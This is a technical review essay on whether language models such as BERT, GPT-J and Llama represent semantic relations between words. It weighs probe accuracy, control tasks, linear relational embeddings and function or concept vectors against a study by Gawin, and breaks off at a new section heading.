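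Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and features they learn early take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the difference in variance between the easy and hard features narrowed. There are also several ways to compute a hard feature, which can spread its variance over more directions. Features that were more common in the training data also took up more variance. Similar biases appeared in transformers. In BERT, the identity and topic of a word are probably much easier to learn than its relation to another word, so relations should account for little of the variance even if BERT used them constantly.

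These networks are only partly comparable to BERT, because they were trained to output the hard feature and nobody has shown that BERT uses what Gawin's probe found. But the experiments do undermine the inference that a model lacks a feature because that feature explains little variance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically for simplified networks without nonlinear steps. Similarity analysis reliably reflects what such networks compute only when the kind of solution they have learned allows just one geometry. Otherwise the scores vary unpredictably, even between networks that compute the same function.

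### The start marker as a summary of a pair

Gawin's choice of vector, the one at the start marker, could also have lowered the score. During pretraining, BERT uses this vector to predict whether one passage follows another. That task doesn't require the vector to summarize two words well, or the distances between such vectors to reflect meaning.

Studies of sentence similarity suggest that distances between pretrained vectors are a poor measure of similarity in meaning. *SBERT-WK* (2020) compared cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity. For pretrained start-marker vectors, the two types of correlation averaged about 0.39 and 0.41, lower than for a method based on static word vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) also found that pretrained BERT did worse than an average of static vectors, whether the sentence vector came from the start marker or from averaging BERT's output over all the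 tokens. Changing the distance measure made little difference.

Even so, *SBERT-WK* found the start marker more suitable than averaging for some classification tasks. Gawin found the same combination of good classification and poor distances, although *SBERT-WK* did not study relations between concepts. Fine-tuning also fixes the distances in both cases, and Rajaee and Pilehvar note that for sentences it does so even with the start marker.

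Averaging a pretrained model's output may be a better starting point. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) compared several ways of turning BERT's output into one vector and found that averaging did best in every category of task. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared similarities between eight language models' internal vectors with similarities derived from the models' own text answers. The mean correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 depending on how the vectors were extracted. Gawin reports a pretrained score for only one kind of vector, so we don't know how much that choice affected the score.

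### Whether the probe found relations

The similarity score may understate how much relational structure the embeddings contain, but the probe's 79% may overstate it because of the single-word shortcuts described earlier. Omer Levy and others documented these shortcuts in 2015 in classifiers that judged whether one word names a kind of another. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains that the classifiers mostly learned whether a single word was a typical category name. *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that could accept (screen, animal) as readily as (dog, animal), because "animal" often appears as the broader term.

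The usual remedy, keeping the training and test words separate, is right for Gawin's question, which is whether BERT represents relations independently of particular words. *Improving Hypernymy Detection* objects that this test is stricter than most applications need, since a system in use will usually have seen at least one of the words before. That is a fair objection if the goal is a useful classifier. For Gawin's question, the fine-tuned model should face the strict test too. *Relational Word Embeddings* found that two methods for improving word vectors with information from lexical databases did worse than ordinary word vectors on a test of kind-of relations with no shared words.

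### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They worked with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and remembering their tags. They then define

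selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe has high selectivity if it is much more accurate on the real task than on arbitrary labels, which it has to memorize. With vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have reached its score on the real tags largely by memorizing. Gawin's probe was linear, which is reassuring, although 71.2% is still a lot of memorization with 45 possible tags.

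The control also changes how one compares layers. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, which has learned nothing about context. But accuracy alone doesn't show that words are harder to identify from the second layer, which makes the probe rely more on what the layer encodes about parts of speech.

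One could adapt the control to Gawin's study by randomly assigning each word to one of three classes and labelling every pair with the class of its second word. If "car" is in class 2, then (wheel, car) and (engine, car) both get the label 2. Suppose seven in ten of the held-back pairs end in a word that also ends a training pair. A probe that had memorised the class of every such word would get all of these pairs right and a third of the rest by chance, for a score of 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 80%. Gawin doesn't report how many words the two sets shared, so we can't tell how close the real data come to this example.

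Gawin's own control can't separate relations from single-word cues, because shuffling the labels among the pairs makes both useless. Shuffling would also hide leakage through words shared between the training and test data, so the fall to chance does not confirm, as Gawin claims, that leakage did not produce the 79%. Hewitt and Liang likewise distinguish labels that are random for each word from labels that are random for each example.

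Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble real language, because a word like "love" must always have the same tag, and that the best way to solve them is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74% on the random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but the other tests suggested that it was the best. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). For Gawin's question, a control score is useful mainly as a warning. A high score would show that the probe could have reached 79% by memorizing, but not that it did.

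### Verbs, nouns and missing baselines

A probe could also do well without remembering any particular word, because ConceptNet's relations tend to take different kinds of phrase. *Assessing the Difficulty of Classifying ConceptNet Relations in a Multi-Label Classification Setting* (Becker, Staniek and colleagues, 2019) lists the typical kinds of phrase for each common relation. The second concept is usually a verb phrase for used-for and capable-of, as in (stove, cook food). For is-a and has-a, both concepts are usually noun phrases. The causes relation takes either kind.

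This reveals much of the answer in Gawin's task. If the second concept were a verb phrase in every functional pair and never in the others, a probe that recognized only verb phrases would get the functional third right. Guessing between the other two classes would bring its accuracy to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%. The real cue is less consistent, but the right baseline is probably well above the one in three that Gawin uses. The functional class was also the easiest for the pretrained probe, as expected if it used this cue. But telling verbs from nouns could not alone explain how well the probe separated the other two classes, with an F1 of 0.75 on kind-of pairs and 0.77 on part-whole pairs.

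Becker and colleagues also did well with static vectors. Their classifier started from word2vec and chose among 14 ConceptNet relations, with an average F1 of 0.71, or 0.65 in a simpler version that averaged the vectors of the words in each phrase. They trained it on about 29,000 pairs and adjusted the vectors during training, so the results aren't directly comparable with Gawin's. But given these results, it's quite possible that static vectors would come close to 79% on three broad classes.

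Their study also included false pairs that a classifier can't reject by the type of phrase alone. To make them, they reversed some related pairs, and in others replaced one concept with another from the same relation. A pair such as (stove, drive to work) looks like a used-for pair but isn't one. The classifier's F1 for recognizing these false pairs was 0.59, compared with 0.68 overall in that version of the task. Adding such pairs to Gawin's data would show whether the probe responds to the relation or only to the kinds of words that usually go with it.

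Two further baselines would show how much of the 79% comes from BERT's pretraining: a probe on static vectors for the same pairs, and a probe on a BERT with random weights. An untrained network can score well because it passes on much of its input. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Merchant and colleagues included both kinds of baseline in their earlier study of relations between nouns in a sentence, and pretrained BERT clearly beat them. Pretraining therefore probably contributes to Gawin's 79% too, but the earlier study doesn't show how much.

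*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a similar standard for detecting whether a model saw a test during training. Braun requires a comparison with random labels and another with the best classifier based on superficial differences in the text. For Gawin's pairs, the superficial classifier could use parts of speech, phrase length and the identity of single words. Only the probe's advantage over this classifier would count as evidence that BERT represents relations.

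### Does structure count if it takes training to find it?

Gawin could accept all the criticism of cosine similarity and still object that a model isn't organized by relation if someone has to train a classifier to find the relations. A printed list of word pairs also contains enough information for a trained reader to sort them by relation, but we wouldn't call the list organized by relation. Hewitt and Liang concede that if a model's vectors preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. So showing that some probe can decode the relations isn't enough to show that the model has what Gawin calls a schema.

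Gawin's standard also matters in practice because many systems search for similar items by cosine. If such a system used these pretrained vectors, it would be hardly any more likely to match (wheel, car) with (finger, hand) than with (stove, cooking), so the relational structure would be almost useless for that search.

But the cosine is also a way of reading the vectors. It compares whole start-marker vectors, with weights that weren't chosen to detect relations. BERT's attention heads multiply vectors by learned matrices before comparing them, which lets them pick out a few directions and ignore the rest, much as a probe does. A faint relational direction could therefore strongly affect what the model does if later layers had learned to use it. Causal tests can check this by changing the direction and observing how the model's behaviour changes, if at all.

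A reasonable middle standard is how much training the probe needs. If a linear probe trained on vehicles and furniture could sort pairs of body parts and countries, it couldn't be relying on remembered words. The vectors would have to represent the relation in a way that carries over across subjects, which is close to what Gawin means by a schema and doesn't require the pairs to cluster. The number of training examples the probe needs is also informative. Hewitt and Liang found that limiting the training data made their part-of-speech probes more selective, which suggests that real regularities take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary labels.

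The best evidence by this standard comes from the tests by Cao and colleagues described earlier. ModernBERT and LLaMA scored low on words the probe had not seen, but they still beat both static vectors and the random control. Pretrained models therefore seem to represent these relations in a way that extends to new words, but much more weakly than a probe accuracy of 79% would suggest.

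## Relations as operations from subject to object

A language model could also represent a relation such as "capital of" as a consistent operation that turns the vector for a country into the vector for its capital. Similarity scores for pairs can miss such an operation, so researchers test for it separately.

The simplest operation is to add one fixed vector, as in the king and queen analogies, but that doesn't work for "next month", which is a 30° turn around the circle of months. A matrix can turn vectors, stretch them and move them closer together, and a single matrix makes the 30° turn for all twelve months. A linear relational embedding (LRE) is a matrix and an offset that together approximate how a model gets from subject to object for one relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found good LREs for about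 half of the relations they tested in GPT-J.

### Building an operator for capitals

To build an LRE for capitals, Hernandez and colleagues start with eight reference countries. For Italy, the procedure is:

1. Give the model the other seven countries with their capitals, followed by "The capital of Italy is".
2. Record the subject vector s, which is the running vector at the last token of "Italy" after an early or middle layer. For capitals in GPT-J, this is layer 3 of 28.
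3. Record the output vector f(s) at the end of the prompt after the last layer. The model uses this vector to score every possible next token, including "Rome".
4. Compute the Jacobian J, a table that gives the change in each number of f(s) per small change in each number of s. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so J has about 16.8 million entries.

After doing this for all eight countries, one can estimate the output vector for a new country, such as France, without running the remaining layers:

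f(s) ≈ mean of f(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ and Jᵢ belong to the reference countries. The first term is their average output vector, which is the same for every new country. The second term estimates how the output changes between the reference countries and France. Collecting everything that doesn't depend on France gives the usual form:

f(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is the average Jacobian, and the offset b is the average of f(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ. This version comes from *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026). Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by β but left β out of the offset.

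The factor β is needed because the average Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. For capitals in GPT-J, the real change was about four times the estimate. Suppose the average output gives "Rome" a score of 5 and "Paris" a score of 2, and the second term adds 2 to "Paris" and takes 0.5 from "Rome". With β = 1, "Rome" scores higher, at 4.5 to 4. With β = 2.25, the value Hernandez and colleagues chose for GPT-J, "Paris" scores higher, at 6.5 to 3.9.

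They then measured *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same most likely next token. A faithful LRE must match the model even when the model is wrong, so if the model answered "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, the LRE would have to give "Sydney" too. Across all relations, average faithfulness was 0.43 with β = 1 and 0.59 with β = 2.25.

A second measure, *causality*, runs the operator backwards. To make the model name Rome as the capital of France, one changes the vector for "France" by

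Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the output vector for Paris and o′ the one for Rome. Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in W, because the weak ones mostly add noise. The edit succeeds if "Rome" becomes the model's top answer.

### Results for 47 relations

The data covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and Hernandez and colleagues tested only the facts that the model completed correctly. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

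| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country and its capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Object and its broader category | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Country and its currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Task and the tool used for it | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Person and their father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company and its chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

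The third row is a kind-of relation and the fifth a functional one, so these two are the closest to the classes in Gawin's study. Results were much better for the kind-of relation, though it had only ten possible answers. The data included no relation between objects and their parts. GPT-J could correctly name the fathers and chief executives in the test, so it must find them in some way that a single matrix and offset don't capture.

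Hernandez and colleagues found two simpler operators less faithful than an LRE. One added a fixed vector, and the other was an LRE that started from the subject's vector before the first layer. The early layers must therefore add information about the subject that the LRE needs. This information was present even when the model's answer was wrong. When prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeated it. On almost 12,000 such prompts, it gave the correct answer 2% of the time, while an LRE applied to the subject's vector gave it 54% of the time.

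The causality scores show that the directions in W affect the model's output, which probes leave open. But an edit counts as a success whenever the answer changes as intended, even if the edit also changes the model's other answers about France. Replacing the whole vector for "France" with the one for "Italy" would also count as a success, and Hernandez and colleagues used this replacement as their upper bound.

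Rohweder and colleagues found the same wide range in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, with faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. The figure for capitals is rough because the data contain only 24 countries, and it may be too high because they chose the layer and β that worked best on the subjects they scored. They also tested one fixed layer and β on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named all 22 capitals correctly, but the LRE named only 12. Those 12 included seven of the nine capitals for countries in the original data and five of the 13 for new countries, which are rarer in text.

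### Why capitals work better than fathers

The causality of a relation's LRE seems to depend heavily on how often the relation's facts appear in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations appeared together in the training text of two OLMo models and GPT-J. In the larger OLMo model, a relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with the causality of its LRE. Average causality passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model.

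Merullo and colleagues also tested the OLMo models at eight points in pretraining, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations above the threshold usually had good LREs even at the earliest point. The operators therefore formed during pretraining, without labelled relations, and the amount of relevant text seems to have mattered more than the stage of training. For food and its country of origin, causality reached 65% while the model's accuracy was still 42%. Conversely, the larger OLMo model could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44% for this relation, whose stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average.

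These are correlations, because training new models on altered text would have been too expensive. Common relations may also have other advantages, such as fewer possible answers. For eight common-sense relations, the correlation fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suggest that counting word pairs is a poor way to count statements of such relations, since a writer can explain what a historian does without using the exact phrase "researching history".

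Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor than frequency. They gave OLMo-3-7B the neutral prompt "France is known for" and calculated the second term of the LRE formula, using other countries as references and leaving out β. The result ranks every token by how strongly the model associates it with France in particular. They then looked up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked for the capital. This readout uses no prompt about capitals and no country–capital pairs.

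The model's answer typically ranked about 7th in the whole vocabulary for capitals and about 5,000th for fathers. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the LREs at 0.74, compared with 0.46 for how often subjects and objects appeared in the same documents. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the number of subjects per answer and for how common the answers were as words. They conclude that an LRE works when the subject readily evokes the answer. When the model wrote freely about a subject, it mentioned the right country for 96% of cities but the father for only 11% of people.

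The result is less stable in other models. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69 in six of them, and in one it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. The readout also predicts poorly at the extremes. If a relation has only two possible answers, as with the gender of a name, an LRE can be faithful with little information about the subject. The score for universities is also misleading, because these studies compare only the first token of each answer and OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people.

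### How a vector could hold many facts

Why would a matrix be able to extract a fact from a subject's vector at all? One possible reason is that the vector already contains the answers to many questions, and the matrix picks one out. For a physicist born in London whose native language is English, the vector might have three blocks:

s = [London | physicist | English]

A matrix that keeps the second block and discards the rest would give the person's occupation. The same matrix would work for everyone whose vector had this layout.

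Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts about N subjects and R relations this way using vectors of 6R log N + 1 numbers. The length of the vectors therefore grows much more slowly than the number of subjects.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training produces this solution. With 16 relations, the models learned every fact with vectors of 128 numbers, but they needed 512 when the subjects' vectors stayed fixed at random values. In the models with learned vectors, a linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the answers from the subjects' vectors. The researchers then froze everything except the subjects' vectors, made up new facts and wrote them directly into those vectors. The network answered many questions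 about the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select the fact for a given relation.

The facts were random, so similar subjects did not have similar answers. The smooth co-occurrence patterns behind the circle of months therefore can't explain this structure, which came from learning to predict the answer to each combination of subject and relation.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps from subjects' vectors to the correct answers in five pretrained models. For facts about people, the mean score (1 divided by the correct answer's rank) rose from 0.44 before the first layer to 0.69 at the best layer. The best layer was usually between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the network. Because these maps are probes trained on correct answers, they show that the facts are decodable, but not that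 the models retrieve them this way.

A poor LRE also doesn't rule out a linear operation, because the Jacobian may be a bad way to find it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce, from a sentence's vector alone, the probabilities that a model gives when asked about the sentence. They asked two instruction-tuned models about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. LREs performed nearly as well as the probes only for truth. For a sentence's language, the probe matched the answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with an F1 score of 0.98. The Llama model was worse at judging subjectivity than always guessing the more common label, but the probe still matched its answers with an F1 of 0.88.

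In the Llama model, a probe could predict the answers about language and tense from early layers, while answers about subjectivity and truth were easiest to predict from the middle layers. Rewording the question usually made little difference in Llama but mattered more in the smaller Gemma model, especially in early layers. These probes are a less demanding test than an LRE because they learned from thousands of sentences, whereas an LRE uses a handful of examples. They also predict properties of sentences, and the same method might not find a linear operation for relations such as father or chief executive.

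### Does fitting an LRE supply the supervision?

A defender of Gawin's view could argue that LREs introduce the same supervision they are supposed to prove absent, because someone chooses eight subjects that share a relation, puts correct pairs in the prompt and names the relation in words.

However, building an LRE does not change the model's weights, and the LRE has to match the model's own output rather than a label. Hernandez and colleagues found that an ordinary linear regression fitted to the same number of examples was less faithful than the LRE. Most of what the LRE captures must therefore come from the Jacobians, which describe the model's existing computation. Merullo and colleagues found that LREs built from examples the model got wrong worked just as well.

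The relation's name in the prompt is a more serious problem, because the model's response to "The capital of" helps to determine both W and b. But once Hernandez and colleagues had built an LRE, it worked similarly well on subject vectors from prompts that contained only the subject. The vector for "France" therefore carries the information about its capital even when the prompt doesn't mention capitals. Rewording the prompt also made little difference. Four versions of the question about capitals gave faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87.

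The readout of Rohweder and colleagues goes further, because it never uses the relation. It shows that much of what makes a relation easy to decode is present in the model's representation of the subject. But it can't replace an LRE, because it doesn't identify which relation links the subject to the object. It might rank "Paris" highly for France without identifying Paris as the capital rather than the largest city. To choose between those relations, the model still needs a prompt that names one of them. That prompt works more like a question than a label, since the model's ability to respond to "capital of" also comes from pretraining.

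### Relations or coarser properties

An LRE that maps cities to countries might find whichever country the model associates with a word, rather than represent "located in" specifically. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's LRE to the subjects of every other relation and scoring the results against the true answers instead of the model's own.

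Most LREs for the original 47 relations did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, many of which shared a type of answer, and found groups of interchangeable LREs for countries, genders and opposites. The LRE for the gender associated with an occupation even did better on personal characteristics than the LRE built for them. Christ and colleagues conclude that LREs extract broad properties, such as "the country of", instead of precise relations.

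They also trained a compact model to generate the matrices for all the relations. With fewer than a million parameters, it did better than 47 separate LREs with about 788 million, though unlike them it was trained on the correct answers. For relations left out of its training, it worked only when a very similar relation had been included. The exception was arithmetic, where it averaged 0.96 on new operations after training on others such as "plus 6" and "minus 9".

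Some of the overlap between LREs has trivial causes. The operator for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the original adjective. "The country of a city" and "the country of a dish" may be two cases of one broader relation. A better test uses two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer, such as a country's capital and its largest city.

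Rohweder and colleagues ran this test by combining the offset from one relation with the matrix from the other. They did the same for the sports athletes play and the positions they play in. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the offset. The "neutral" column replaces the matrix term with a version of their relation-free readout.

| Offset from | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Neutral | Offset alone |
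|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The matrix for largest cities still produced 12 capitals when combined with the offset for capitals. The offset seems to determine which relation the LRE computes, while the matrix provides information about the subject that is relevant to several relations. So Christ and colleagues are probably right that much of the operator is not specific to one relation, but the complete operator can still distinguish a capital from a largest city.

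This evidence comes from only two pairs of relations, and Rohweder and colleagues chose β after looking at results for some of the same subjects. The mother and father relations would be a harder test, because both answers are people's names, but the LREs for those relations almost never give the correct answer, so the swap can't be tested on them.

### Kind-of and part-of hierarchies

Most of these studies concern facts about people, places and companies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* applied LREs to kind-of and part-of relations, including chains such as the one from Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. Sakata and colleagues built a separate operator for each level of a hierarchy in each of five subject areas. They applied the operator in reverse to a parent, such as "Japan", to get a direction that should be strong in the vectors for its parts.

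They tested the operators on branches of the hierarchy not used to build them. For places, they built the operators from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct parent had the strongest direction for 68% of places, 72% of organisms and 89% of people. A linear classifier did worse in every domain, even though it had seen some of the test data.

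Adding one parent's direction and subtracting another's changed which of the two the model preferred 57% to 67% of the time in those three areas. But for organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest model, edits succeeded only 12% of the time on examples that all four tested models knew, even though the correct parent had the strongest direction 80% of the time. A direction can therefore identify a relation reliably while having little influence on the model's answer, at least with this method of editing.

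The operators used different directions for different subject areas, although the hierarchies had a similar shape in each. This falls short of the general schema Gawin was looking for, in which a city in a country and a wheel on a car would be instances of the same relation. Tests on places also cover only one sense of "part of", and nobody has yet shown that a single operator works for both places and the components of objects.

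## Relations shown by examples in the prompt

Gawin gave BERT two words and a separator. Nothing in that input indicates that the relation between the words matters more than their topic, so the low similarity score might reflect the input as much as the model. A person who saw only "wheel, car" might also think of vehicles first. Other studies have tested inputs that make the relation clear. Most of them do not change the model's weights, so any grouping by relation must come from the prompt and what the model learned in training.

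### Sentences that state the relation

Bouraoui and colleagues found that small changes in wording affected how BERT completed a sentence. It completed "Recessions are caused by" with "inflation", but "Recessions are often caused by" with "stress". So they searched Wikipedia for good sentences instead of writing their own.

They started with sentences that mention a known pair, such as Paris and France. To choose among these, they put other known pairs into each sentence, hid one word of the pair, and counted how often BERT's top guesses included the hidden word. A sentence about an airport that serves the capital of a country works for many pairs, while one about the Eiffel Tower works only for Paris. The table compares the selected sentences with short hand-written ones, using F1 scores out of 100 for judging whether a new pair has the relation.

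| Relation | Hand-written sentence | Hand-written | From Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "… is the capital of …" | 51.4 | 89.5 |
| Currency | "… is the currency of …" | 46.2 | 93.6 |
| Object and location | "… is found in the …" | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| Concealment | "… is used to conceal …" | 25.7 | 52.7 |

The Wikipedia scores combine many sentences per relation, which may explain part of the gap. But more sentences alone didn't raise the scores. On the word2vec analogy set, F1 was 77.0 with the best 100 sentences and 65.8 with 1,000 sentences that had passed only a rougher filter.

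These results show that the wording around a pair matters a lot, but they come from a fine-tuned BERT, and Bouraoui and colleagues did not test pairs on their own.

### How examples produce a function vector

Solved examples in the prompt are another way to show a relation, and they need no fine-tuning. If the prompt pairs hot with cold and big with small, then ends with "clean", a good model will answer "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the relation from the examples to the answer. Their procedure has five steps:

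1. Run the model on many clean prompts, in which all the examples show one relation, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might go with "small". The examples no longer share a relation.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the clean prompts.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer:

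   effect = P(answer, with the replacement) − P(answer, without it)

5. Average the effect over many relations and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest averages.

If the probability of "dirty" is 0.05 on the corrupted prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, that head's effect is 0.10. The function vector for a relation is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on clean prompts for that relation. Todd and colleagues used only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads.

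They then gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the function vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and in the largest Llama 2 model from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test included only words that the models got right when given ten good examples. Averaging the whole running vector instead of selected heads brought GPT-J to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters. Kang and colleagues later tuned these function vectors.

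The vectors also worked outside the prompts that produced them. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed "The word x means" with a correct opposite 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5% without it. With 20 other layouts for the examples, accuracy on a lone word averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. Because function vectors worked across prompts, many researchers came to treat them as representations of the relation itself.

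### Grouping by format and grouping by relation

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested that interpretation with the same kind of similarity analysis that Gawin used. They chose seven relations: opposites, synonyms, a thing and its category, cause and effect, translation, present and past tense, and singular and plural. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. Each open prompt contained five solved examples, and each multiple-choice prompt contained three. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

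They scored every attention head by comparing its outputs with an ideal pattern, in which prompts are alike if they show the same relation, whatever the format. A perfect head would score about 0.60, because only 14% of the comparisons involve the same relation. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. A function vector comes instead from the heads with the largest effect on the answer.

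Function vectors grouped mainly by question format. In the larger Llama model, vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when their prompts used the same format. The vector for opposites from open questions was almost at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. This did not change when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter.

Concept vectors grouped by relation across the formats. In all four models, they scored higher than function vectors for relation and lower for question type. Roughly, a concept vector represents "opposites" where a function vector represents "opposites in multiple choice". Concept vectors still retained some information about format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type, and function vectors did group by relation among multiple-choice prompts alone.

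In every model, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors had none in common. This is unsurprising in the larger Llama model, which has 5,120 heads, because two unrelated rankings of that many heads would almost never share one of their top five. Among the top 100, the two lists shared six heads, where chance predicts about two, so the heads are largely distinct but overlap slightly more than chance predicts.

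### Steering a model between two relations

To see what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two relations. A prompt might give three examples of opposites, then two of English-to-French translation, then a new English word. The models usually translated the new word. Adding a vector for opposites should make them give its opposite instead.

For the word "salty", the larger Llama model at first gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows, for each format of the prompts that the vector came from, which token gained the most probability after a vector for opposites was added.

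| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" is the start of *sucré*, French for sweet, so the function vector from French prompts encoded the language as well as the relation. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts also encoded the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Concept vectors from English prompts could even steer the model towards Spanish opposites in a Spanish version of the task, so they don't seem to specify the language.

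This result is for one word, and Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention and the number of heads using prompts about opposites. The pattern was similar but less clear across the other relations. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), measured this in two sizes of Llama 3.1. Function vectors produced the right kind of answer about 50% and 58% of the time, while concept vectors did so 14% and 2% of the time. A concept vector seems to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, whereas a function vector can make the model perform the task without any examples.

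### One example or several

The 2025 study offers the most direct evidence on whether a bare pair is too little input. The larger Llama model's concept vectors grouped prompts by surface features when each prompt contained one solved example, but mostly by relation when it contained two, much as with five. Accuracy and the similarity score rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off.

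This makes sense, because one pair can fit many relations. "Hot, cold" could be a pair of opposites, two temperatures or two kinds of tap. Adding "big, small" rules out most of the alternatives. Gawin's input resembles the one-example case, so even a model that represents relations well would probably score low on it.

The 2025 study used three relations (opposites, categories and translation) in equal numbers, so the highest possible score is about 0.82, as in Gawin's test. The best attention head scored 0.75, while Gawin's BERT reached 0.77, but only after fine-tuning. A few examples in a prompt can therefore produce almost as much clustering in part of a model as fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pairs. But the 2025 score is for prompts and comes from one head, selected from thousands in a far larger model, whereas Gawin's is for single pairs and uses BERT's whole vector.

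### "Previous" and "next"

In the same study, examples did not have this effect for the relations "previous" and "next", which Opiełka and colleagues tested in two kinds of task. One used familiar lists, as in Monday to Tuesday or *a* to *b*. The other showed a jumbled row of symbols and words, and the answer was the item just before or after an asterisk. No attention head scored above 0.16, where the maximum possible score for two relations is about 0.87.

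The larger model still did the tasks, with 98% accuracy on the lists and 62% on the rows. So it must have used something other than a shared representation of "next" that shows up as clusters. It may have used a consistent operation, like the turn around the circle of months.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that the model performs worse because it lacks a representation of "next". They gave it a shuffled alphabet and asked it to continue letter patterns, such as *abc* becoming *abd*. Accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to 10% with two letters shuffled and zero with ten. This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly, since 35% is already poor and a shuffled alphabet makes the task harder in other ways. They also acknowledge that cosine similarity might not detect a nonlinear representation of "next".

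### Could the choice of heads explain the clusters?

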